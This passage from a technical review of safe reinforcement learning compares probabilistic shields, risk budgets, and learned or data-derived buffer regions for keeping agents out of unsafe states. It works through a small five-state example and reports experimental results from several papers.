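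Heck and colleagues propose two simple compromises. Their optimistic shield adds up the extra risk along the agent's current route, weighted by that route's probability, and assumes the agent would take the safest actions on all other routes. It never blocks a safe policy but can allow unsafe ones. In the example above, no route contributes more than 0.39, so the shield allows the policy with a risk of 0.8. Their pessimistic shield assumes the agent would take the most dangerous actions on all other routes. It is always safe, but in their experiments it allowed hardly any risk.

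A better compromise is to allow risky choices in the order the agent proposes them. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, the algorithm checks every choice the agent proposed, together with the route that led to it. It adds the choice if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. Over time, the shield approaches a point where allowing any further policy would make it unsafe.

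The order of the proposals affects which actions the shield allows. In the example, if the agent reaches state 2 by taking action 1 in state 1 and first proposes action 1 there, this choice uses 0.33 of the risk limit of 0.5. The shield then rejects action 1 in state 3, reached by action 2, because it would add another 0.39, even though it earns more. The algorithm must also wait until the episode ends before adding a choice. If it added choices immediately, it could allow action 1 in whichever of states 2 and 3 the agent reached. Either choice is safe alone, but a policy that proposed action 1 wherever it went would have a risk of 0.8.

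In a power-management test with a risk limit of 0.01, an additive shield that scored actions one at a time allowed every action of a reward-seeking agent, and the resulting risk was 0.479. The gradually built shield kept the risk at 0.01 while allowing 79% of the agent's actions. In a drone-delivery test with a risk limit of 0.2, the gradually built shield allowed 54% of actions, compared with 21% for a zero-risk shield. All of these shields require the designer to know the transition probabilities.

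### Giving the agent a risk budget

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the conflict by making the agent declare its plans for the routes it might not take. The method adds a risk budget b to the state, starting at p. Before each move, the agent chooses its action probabilities and also a budget b(y) for each possible next state y. These choices must satisfy

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\sum_y P(x,a,y)\,b(y)\ \le\ b,\qquad S^*(y)\le b(y)\le 1.$$

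The average budget therefore never rises. Since S* is 1 in U, every episode that ends there has a final budget of 1, so the probability of entering U is at most p. Barrier certificates rely on the same argument.

In the five-state example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and can assign 0.16 to state 2 and 0.8 to state 3. These budgets average 0.5 under the best policy's choice in state 1. The agent can then always take action 1 in state 3. If it had assigned 0.5 to both states, it could take action 1 in state 3 with a probability of at most 0.625. The impossibility proof does not apply here, because a larger budget for state 2 always leaves less for state 3.

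The agent learns from rewards how to divide its budget, and the best policy it can find this way is also the best safe policy. This requires exact values of S*. If the designer can only approximate them, the estimates must not be lower than the true values, because no policy can stay within a budget below the true minimum risk. Ordinary value iteration starts from zero and approaches S* from below, so the method uses variants that give an upper bound.

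In tests on grid worlds, a media-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man, with risk limits from 0.001 to 0.05, the shielded agent stayed safe throughout training. The Pac-Man model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The agent usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one, and much more slowly when the most direct route was too dangerous. It collected more reward than two standard algorithms for constrained problems. But like the gradually built shields, the method needs the probabilities of all moves that affect safety.

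### Budgets when the probabilities are uncertain

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend risk budgets to uncertainty sets, as in an interval MDP. The average next budget must stay within the current one under the worst transition probabilities in the set. They prove that, if the worst-case S* is exact, the shield allows only policies that are safe for every MDP in the set and gives up none of the reward such policies can earn. If the set contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the safety guarantee also holds with 95% confidence.

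They estimate the intervals from samples, whether or not the graph is known. If it is unknown, the designer must know a minimum size p_min for every positive transition probability, as in the analogy method of Roderick and colleagues. The sampling has found every possible next state once the lower bounds for the observed states add up to more than 1 − p_min. In the five-state example, with p_min at 0.1 and 95% confidence over all 50 combinations of state, action and next state, it takes 73 trials of action 2 in state 3, all leading to the goal, to show that the goal is the only possible next state. It takes about 760,000 trials if p_min is 0.00001, and none if the designer knows the graph.

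In the experiments, a simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no policy could meet the limit, so no shield could be built. Every shield with intervals that could be built met the required level of safety in testing. A shield that treated observed frequencies as exact often earned more reward with little data but frequently broke the limit. Each safety evaluation used only 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a risk of up to 18%, so the main evidence that the new shields are safe is the proof.

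The simulator is essential, because the samples include the dangerous actions, which a physical system could not safely try thousands of times.

Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026) presented *ProSh*, a shielding method that does not use a model, at the AAMAS conference. The method, which first appeared in 2025, gives the agent a budget for expected discounted cost and learns a backup critic, which estimates the lowest cost achievable after each action. If the agent's plan exceeds the budget, the shield mixes it with the action that has the lowest estimated cost.

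Suppose entering U has a cost of 1, discounting is negligible, and the agent in state 3 has a budget of 0.5 and proposes action 1. If the critic correctly estimates the cost at 0.8, the shield lets the agent take action 1 with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the critic estimates the cost at 0.4, the action appears to be within budget, so the agent takes it every time and its risk is 0.8.

The guarantee reflects this dependence on the critic. With a starting budget x₀, the expected cost is at most

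$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where Δ_b is the critic's largest error for any state and action, and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound, which is useless when the cost stands for a probability. To add no more than 0.05, the critic must be accurate to within 0.00025 everywhere, including for dangerous actions that the agent has hardly tried. The bound holds throughout training, but it means little while the critic is inaccurate.

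In simulated robot tasks, ProSh kept penalties for unsafe behavior low during training. Only one of the competing algorithms was about as safe, and it earned less reward. The proof that ProSh can find a nearly optimal policy covers only deterministic environments.

### Learning the probabilities during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows the transition graph but not the probabilities, and has no simulator that can start in any state. The agent starts learning immediately. The algorithm estimates the probabilities from the agent's episodes and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes by default.

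The shield allows an action if the agent could follow it with a policy whose estimated risk of entering U within the next h steps is at most θ. By default, h = 100 and θ = 0.05. If no action passes this test, the shield allows every action whose estimated probability of staying safe is within κ = 0.01 of the best available. The agent ignores the shield on 5% of its steps and picks any action at random, because otherwise it might never collect the data that would show a blocked action to be safe.

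Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the probabilities:

- MAP gives a single estimate for each probability, smoothed as though the agent had already seen each possible outcome several times.
- PAC gives intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence.
- LUI, the default, starts with a wide interval that counts as much as 5 to 10 observations, and narrows it as data arrive. It has no such guarantee.

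With PAC and LUI, the shield can use either the worst or the best probabilities in the intervals. The choice matters most for actions the agent has not tried. In state 3 of the five-state example, a shield based on the worst case blocks action 1 at first, while one based on the best case allows it until the agent has collected enough data.

LUI also needs far less data than PAC. Suppose an action in the five-state example had a hazard of 0.01. With 90% confidence overall, PAC's worst-case estimate of that hazard would fall below 0.05 after roughly 1,660 trials, compared with about 240 for LUI. If the shield blocks one of two actions, the agent takes the blocked action on only 2.5% of its visits, so these trials would take about 66,000 visits with PAC and 9,600 with LUI.

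No variant has a proven bound on risk during training. Even with exact estimates, the shield would not account for the risk that the agent has already taken, so twenty actions with a hazard of 0.04 each could all pass, for a total risk of 0.56. When no action in a state passes, the shield allows every action whose worst-case estimate is within κ of the best. At first, this rule can allow every action, because the estimates may all be equally bad.

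Random exploration adds a risk that the shield cannot reduce. In the five-state example, it leads to U in about 2% of episodes, even if the shield otherwise allows only action 2 in the buffer. The risk can be much greater in longer episodes. An agent that spends 100 steps in states where one of four actions always leads into U has a 72% chance of picking that action at random at least once.

Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times in five simulated environments. In most of them, the agent entered unsafe states during training about as often as one whose shield used the true probabilities. With the default settings, the final policy's risk ranged from 0% to 8.3%. The highest risk was in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, where usually no action met the 5% threshold. Worst-case estimates did not always produce the safer policy there. The agent soon found an imperfect route,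 and the shield kept it on that route because less explored alternatives had higher estimated risk.

The number of steps the shield looks ahead had a large effect in two of the environments. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a delayed danger. In the gravity task, it earns rewards by passing close to a gravity well.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: final risk | Gravity: reward | Gravity: final risk |
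|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A limit on the risk over the next 50 steps guarantees little about later dangers. Rebuilding the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 cut the final risk from 8.2% to 0% in the gravity task but raised it from 4.0% to 9.7% in a task where an ant has to get past a predator.

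A known graph could support a guarantee from the first episode if the shield used risk budgets instead. In the five-state example, the agent could start by taking action 1 in state 3 half the time, because the risk would then be at most 0.5 even if the hazard were 1. After 100 trials with 80 entries into U, the upper bound on the hazard would be about 0.9, and the same budget would allow the action 56% of the time. The confidence intervals would have to remain valid through repeated updates, and the agent could explore only within its budget. Neither Brorholt and colleagues nor Hamel-De le Court and colleagues test this combination.

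## How the position and width of the buffer change the guarantee

A transition graph shows which states border U, and a designer can follow its arrows backwards to find states further away. The buffer can therefore be one step wide, several steps wide, or as large as the whole living set. A designer without a graph can fall back on the whole living set. The width doesn't change the maximum bound, under which no living state is riskier than the riskiest buffer state. It does affect how freely the agent can explore, how much harm a mistake in drawing the buffer does, and how tight some other bounds are.

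### From one step to the whole living set

The narrowest buffer, B₁, contains only the living states that border U. Each wider buffer adds the states that can reach the previous one in a single move:

$$B_{k+1}=B_k\cup\{x\in H:\ P(x,a,y)>0\ \text{for some action } a \text{ and some } y\in B_k\}.$$

B_k therefore contains every living state from which the agent could enter U within k steps. Control engineers call this a backward reachable set. In the five-state example, B₁ is {2, 3} and B₂ contains every living state. On an open grid with one forbidden square and moves in four directions, the buffer has 4 squares for k = 1, 12 for k = 2 and 40 for k = 4.

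A one-step buffer may be too narrow because the baseline policy needs a safe action in every buffer state. A car that takes two steps to stop has no safe action one step from a wall, so the designer has to treat that state as forbidden too and draw the buffer around the enlarged set.

*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) reports that the running time of this kind of backward enlargement grows only in proportion to the number of transitions. But in the paper's tests, which had up to 80 integer variables, the method ran out of memory while listing the failure states. Binary decision diagrams, which store large sets compactly, could hold the failure states but grew too large after a few backward steps. An algorithm that started from a policy and searched forward for safe alternatives settled almost every case within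 a second. In a large system, an agent can similarly search k steps ahead to test whether its current state belongs to the buffer, without listing the whole buffer.

### A two-step buffer learned from collisions

An agent can also learn to recognise buffer states in a harmless environment. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) trained an agent for 4,000 episodes on a 10 by 10 grid with a moving obstacle. They marked the states from which a collision followed within two steps, then trained a classifier to recognise such states from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them.

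Entezami and colleagues tested the classifier on three new 15 by 15 grids. The agent learned as usual, choosing 20% of its actions at random, until the classifier detected a buffer state. A fixed safe policy then took over, and the agent moved out of the obstacle's path if necessary and waited. They ran each test 20 times for 2,000 episodes, with two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA.

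| Algorithm | Grid | Collisions, ordinary exploration | Collisions, with buffer | Goal reached, ordinary exploration | Goal reached, with buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 67.9% | 86.0% |
| Q-learning | 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 84.9% | 96.5% |
| Q-learning | 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| SARSA | 1 | 17.0% | 1.1% | 77.2% | 89.2% |
| SARSA | 2 | 10.1% | 0.9% | 89.5% | 98.7% |
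| SARSA | 3 | 9.2% | 2.7% | 90.6% | 97.2% |

The buffer cut collisions by 63% to 94%, and the agent also reached the goal more often. Some of the improvement may have come from the agent's ability to stand still, which only the safe policy allowed, rather than from detecting danger. Entezami and colleagues tested only a two-step buffer, so the experiment doesn't show whether two steps is a good width.

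The remaining collisions are too frequent for a strict risk limit, and classifier errors are one likely cause. With Q-learning data, the classifier had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 score of 0.83, a measure that combines missed and false detections. If half of its errors were misses, it overlooked about one buffer state in six. The training data may also omit dangerous states, because a state looks safe if a collision was possible from it but never happened. Entezami and colleagues warn against relying on the method alone in sensitive settings such as medicine.

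### Thicker buffers and outer layers

Suppose that B is a valid buffer for every living starting state, and that the designer adds more living states to get a larger buffer B′. For a fixed policy, the highest risk in B′ cannot be lower than in B, because B′ contains all the states of B. It cannot be higher either, because the maximum bound for B already covers the added states. The same argument applies when the buffer grows to fill the living set, so

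$$\max_{z\in B}S(z)=\max_{z\in B'}S(z)=\max_{z\in H}S(z).$$

Making the buffer thicker therefore doesn't help a designer who measures a policy's risk there, but moving the boundary outwards can help if the designer leaves out the states nearest to U.

Consider a robot in a corridor with stairs at one end and a charging dock at the other, five steps from the stairs. Positions 1 to 4 lie between them, with position 1 beside the stairs. On each step, the robot moves towards the dock with probability 0.8 and towards the stairs with probability 0.2.

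| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reaching the stairs before the dock | 0.249 | 0.062 | 0.015 | 0.003 |

The buffer {1} gives a bound of 0.249, and widening it to {1, 2} doesn't change the bound. But a robot that starts in position 4 has to pass through position 2 to reach the stairs, so the risk in position 2 alone also bounds its risk. That bound is 0.062, about a quarter of the first.

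More generally, suppose that every route from x into U crosses an outer layer L₂ and later an inner layer L₁. Every route from L₂ into U still has to cross L₁, so applying the maximum bound twice gives

$$S(x)\ \le\ \max_{z\in L_2}S(z)\ \le\ \max_{z\in L_1}S(z).$$

The outer layer protects the robot only if it starts beyond that layer. A robot that starts in position 1 can reach the stairs without crossing position 2. To cover that start, the designer has to add position 1 to the buffer, and the bound returns to 0.249.

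Layers also let the agent learn part of its risk without danger. The robot reaches position 3 from position 4 before the dock with probability 0.2, then position 2 from position 3 with probability 0.238, and position 1 from position 2 with probability 0.247. It can measure all three by counting, as long as it switches to a harmless action whenever it arrives beside the stairs. Their product is 0.012, which bounds the risk from position 4 even if the designer assumes that position 1 always leads to the stairs. If a layer contains several states, the designer must use the highest crossing probability among them.

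### Buffers with gaps

A designer who overlooks a dangerous state leaves a gap in the buffer. Let b be the probability that the agent, from its starting state x, enters U without ever visiting the buffer, and let M be the highest risk in the buffer. The agent cannot both visit the buffer and bypass it, so it visits the buffer with probability at most 1 − b. Adding the two ways of entering U gives

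$$S(x)\ \le\ (1-b)M+b\ =\ M+(1-M)\,b\ \le\ M+b.$$

The bound therefore grows by at most the probability of bypassing the buffer. Suppose the designer overlooks state 2 in the five-state example and uses only state 3 as the buffer. Under the baseline policy with q = 0.9 and a coin toss in state 1, the risk in state 3 is 0.08. The agent bypasses state 3 on its way into U in 4% of episodes, so the bound rises from 0.08 to about 0.117, compared with a true risk of 0.087.

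This formula uses the true risk M, which includes anything that happens after the agent leaves the buffer. If the designer has only limited the hazards inside the buffer, as in the baseline theorem, they have to add the probability that the agent's last step into U starts outside the buffer, rather than b. This probability counts such steps whether or not the agent visited the buffer earlier. Suppose a delivery robot passes a staircase with a buffer early in every episode and one without a buffer later. It never bypasses the buffer, so b is zero, but it may still fall down the second staircase.

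That probability also depends on the policy. If 300 episodes pass without such an entry, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.01 with 95% confidence, but only for the policy the agent followed. If the agent later finds more reward near the unmarked staircase, it may pass the staircase far more often.

A wider buffer offers some protection against missed states. An agent that starts outside a k-step buffer must pass through at least k buffer states, counting repeat visits, before entering U, so a detector that checks every step has at least k chances to flag one. If it missed each state independently with probability 1/6, it would miss both of the last two with probability 1/36. In practice, its errors are likely to cluster because neighbouring states look alike. A warning on the last step may also come too late.

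### One limit for the whole buffer

Using the maximum bound to choose a policy can rule out the best one. In the five-state example, the best policy has a risk of 0.8 in state 3, so it fails the requirement that every buffer state be 0.5-safe.

The best policy that meets the stricter requirement takes action 1 in state 3 with probability 0.625, which earns 2.875 from there. In state 2, it can take action 1 with probability at most 4/7, because its other action sometimes leads to state 3. This earns about 1.818. State 3 is worth more, so the agent takes action 2 in state 1, for a total reward of

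$$1+0.1\times1.818+0.9\times2.875\approx3.769,$$

compared with 3.969 under a limit at the start only. The loss of 0.2 is about 5% of the reward, but it takes up a larger share of what the agent could gain by accepting risk, especially when the limit is strict.

| Risk limit p | Best reward, limit at the start only | Best reward, limit in every buffer state | Loss | Loss as a share of the gain over the best risk-free policy |
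|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.555 | 2.372 | 0.18 | 49% |
| 0.3 | 3.281 | 3.074 | 0.21 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 3.969 | 3.769 | 0.20 | 11% |

At p = 0.1, the best policy with a limit only at the start reaches state 3 in 28% of episodes and takes the dangerous action there 45% of the time. The risk in state 3 is then 0.357, but the risk from the start is only 0.1 because most episodes never reach state 3. A limit of 0.1 in every buffer state applies regardless of how likely the agent is to reach each one, so it cuts the dangerous action in state 3 to 12.5% of visits.

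A wider buffer doesn't make this drawback worse, because setting a limit in every state of any valid buffer is equivalent to setting the same limit in every living state. To reduce the drawback, the designer can give different buffer states different limits, as shields with risk budgets do.

### What width costs the baseline policy

A wider buffer makes an agent that follows the baseline policy cautious in more places. In the five-state example, the only state left to add is state 1, where both actions are harmless. Suppose that the agent treats action 2 as the safe action there too, with q = 0.9. It then reaches state 2 first with probability 0.18 and state 3 with probability 0.82, and its risk is

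$$0.18\times0.0944+0.82\times0.08\approx0.083.$$

When the agent chose its action in state 1 by coin toss, the risk was 0.087. The wider buffer therefore makes the agent only slightly safer, and the agent tries action 1 in state 1 a fifth as often. The best policy takes that action 46% of the time, so the agent needs to learn about it.

| Buffer | True risk | Bound from T = 5 steps | Bound from buffer visits | Use of action 1 in state 1 |
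|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 2 and 3 | 0.087 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 50% |
| All living states | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.202 | 10% |

The bound based on buffer visits almost doubles even though the true risk falls. Adding state 1 to the buffer raises the average number of visits from 1.1 to 2.02, because the designer now counts visits to state 1 as if they could be dangerous. To keep the bound at 0.5, the agent has to take the safe action at least 75% of the time with the wide buffer, compared with 55% with the narrow one. The bound based on T doesn't change, because it already counts every step.

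Widening the buffer can restrict exploration far more in a system where the agent spends most of its time away from danger. The delivery robot described earlier spends four of up to 1,000 steps beside a staircase and has a risk limit of 0.1. Suppose it has two actions in every state. If the buffer covers every living state and the designer knows only T, the robot can take an untested action on at most 0.01% of steps, or once in ten full-length episodes. If the buffer covers only the states beside the staircase, the robot can choose between the two actions with equal probability on the other 996 steps, taking the less familiar one about 498 times per episode.

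### Regret with and without a known buffer

In 2024 and 2026, Mazumdar and colleagues tested whether knowing the buffer speeds up learning in the five-state example. One agent used the baseline only in states 2 and 3 and tossed a coin in state 1. The other used the baseline in all three living states, as an agent that didn't know the buffer would have to. The agent with the known buffer had lower total regret in both the 2024 test, which used p-safe RL, and the 2026 test, which used the entropy-regularised version. They concluded that this agent learned a better policy, but total regret also includes the reward lost before the agent found its final policy.

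The baselines explain little of the difference. They earn 2.317 per episode with the known buffer and 2.306 without it, and both fall about 1.65 short of the best policy. Almost all of any visible gap must therefore arise after the agent starts using its own policies.

With the published confidence widths, knowing the buffer would even delay the first acceptable plan. In a run of 20,000 episodes, the agent with the known buffer finds its first acceptable plan after about 15,000 episodes. The agent with the wide buffer finds one after about 10,600, because it takes action 2 in state 1 on 90% of visits instead of 50% and so gathers data about one safe route much faster. Finding a plan earlier is not an immediate advantage, however, because the first plan has to take action 2 almost everywhere and earns only about 2.02, less than either baseline. Which agent has the lower total regret may therefore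 depend on the run length and the confidence widths.

The example is also too small to show how useful a buffer is. The two agents treat only one state differently, and that state has two harmless actions with the same reward. A useful test would have many living states far from U and would compare buffers of several widths, including some with gaps. Neither paper reports such a test.

### Finding a region from data

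If the designer doesn't know where the danger lies, the agent's usual routes may help in deciding where to draw a boundary. Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2023), in *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, look for a small set of states that a given policy rarely leaves, which they call a SafeZone. Its escape probability is the chance that an episode of H steps visits at least one state outside it. They aim to find the smallest SafeZone whose escape probability is at most a given limit ρ.

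If a SafeZone contains no forbidden states, which its definition doesn't require, the agent has to leave it before entering U. The states just outside the zone then form an outer layer, though the zone itself isn't a buffer. The risk of entering U is at most the escape probability times the highest risk just after an escape. If the agent escapes in 10% of episodes and then switches to a baseline with a risk of at most 0.1, its total risk is at most 0.01. It has to keep following the baseline until the episode ends, because otherwise it could return to the zone and escape again.

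Finding the smallest zone is NP-hard, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities and episodes last only two steps. The proof uses a graph in which every point has d neighbours and an agent moves to a random neighbour on each step. If the agent starts in a clique, a group of points that are all neighbours of one another, it stays inside for two steps with probability at least ((k − 1)/d)², where k is the number of points in the clique. Groups of k points that aren't cliques can't guarantee as high a probability. An algorithm that found the smallest zone could therefore also find cliques, a problem with no known efficient solution.

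Cohen and colleagues settle for an approximation of the best zone. Their algorithm repeatedly samples an episode and counts the states that are not yet in the zone. If there are n new states, it adds them all with probability 1/n and otherwise discards the episode. It stops when the estimated escape probability falls to about 2ρ. Each episode with new states adds one state on average, however many it contains. As long as the escape probability is above 2ρ, episodes that stay inside the best zone therefore add at least as many states, on average, as those that leave it, so at most half of the added states are expected to lie outside the best zone.

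Repeated runs give a zone that, with 99% probability, has an escape probability of at most 2ρ + 2ε and at most 2 + δ times as many states as the smallest zone for ρ. The designer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values require more episodes. Choosing the most visited states instead can work much worse. On a 30 by 30 grid, the 60 most visited squares contained no complete route from the start to the goal. The new algorithm found some complete routes with the same number of squares, and with 250 of the 900 squares it covered more than 80% of test episodes.

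The main drawback for a learner near forbidden states is that the algorithm needs episodes from the policy it analyses, including any that end in U. The zone also applies only to that policy. Cohen and colleagues leave open how to find a good policy with a small zone.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) looks for the largest region that an agent can explore safely, regardless of which policy it follows. It considers systems in which each action has a single outcome that the agent doesn't know in advance. The algorithm keeps a set of possible outcomes for every state and action. It finds the largest zone in which the agent can stay whatever the true outcomes are, then collects data there and rules out outcomes that contradict the data or a known Lipschitz constant. It alternates between these two steps until neither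 makes further progress. At the edge of the final zone, some actions keep the agent inside and others might not, so the edge states form a one-step buffer around the states that the agent cannot certify as safe.

Ruling out every impossible outcome is again as hard as finding cliques, so Yang and colleagues use a faster test that fails to rule out some of them. In their experiments the agent never broke a constraint, but the size of the safe zone it found depended sharply on the information it was given at the start. When the task was to control an object's position and speed, the agent found the whole of the largest safe zone with the correct Lipschitz constant of 1.73 and with a constant of 1.90, but only about 1% of it with a constant of 2.00. Reducing the radius of the region where it was given the exact dynamics from two units to one cut the share it found from 100% to 0.44%. On a pendulum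 task, it found 52% with the default settings and 10% when the initial uncertainty was a third larger.

Early work on p-safety used barrier functions to verify fixed controllers. These functions avoid a single sharp boundary because any level of the function can serve as an outer layer. For example, an agent that starts at a value of 0.01 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching the states with a value of 0.1 or more. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns a barrier function together with the policy, without knowing the system's dynamics, and replaces actions that the function classifies as unsafe. Its guarantees improve as the agent explores, so they are weakest at the start of training, when the agent has the least information about where the danger is.
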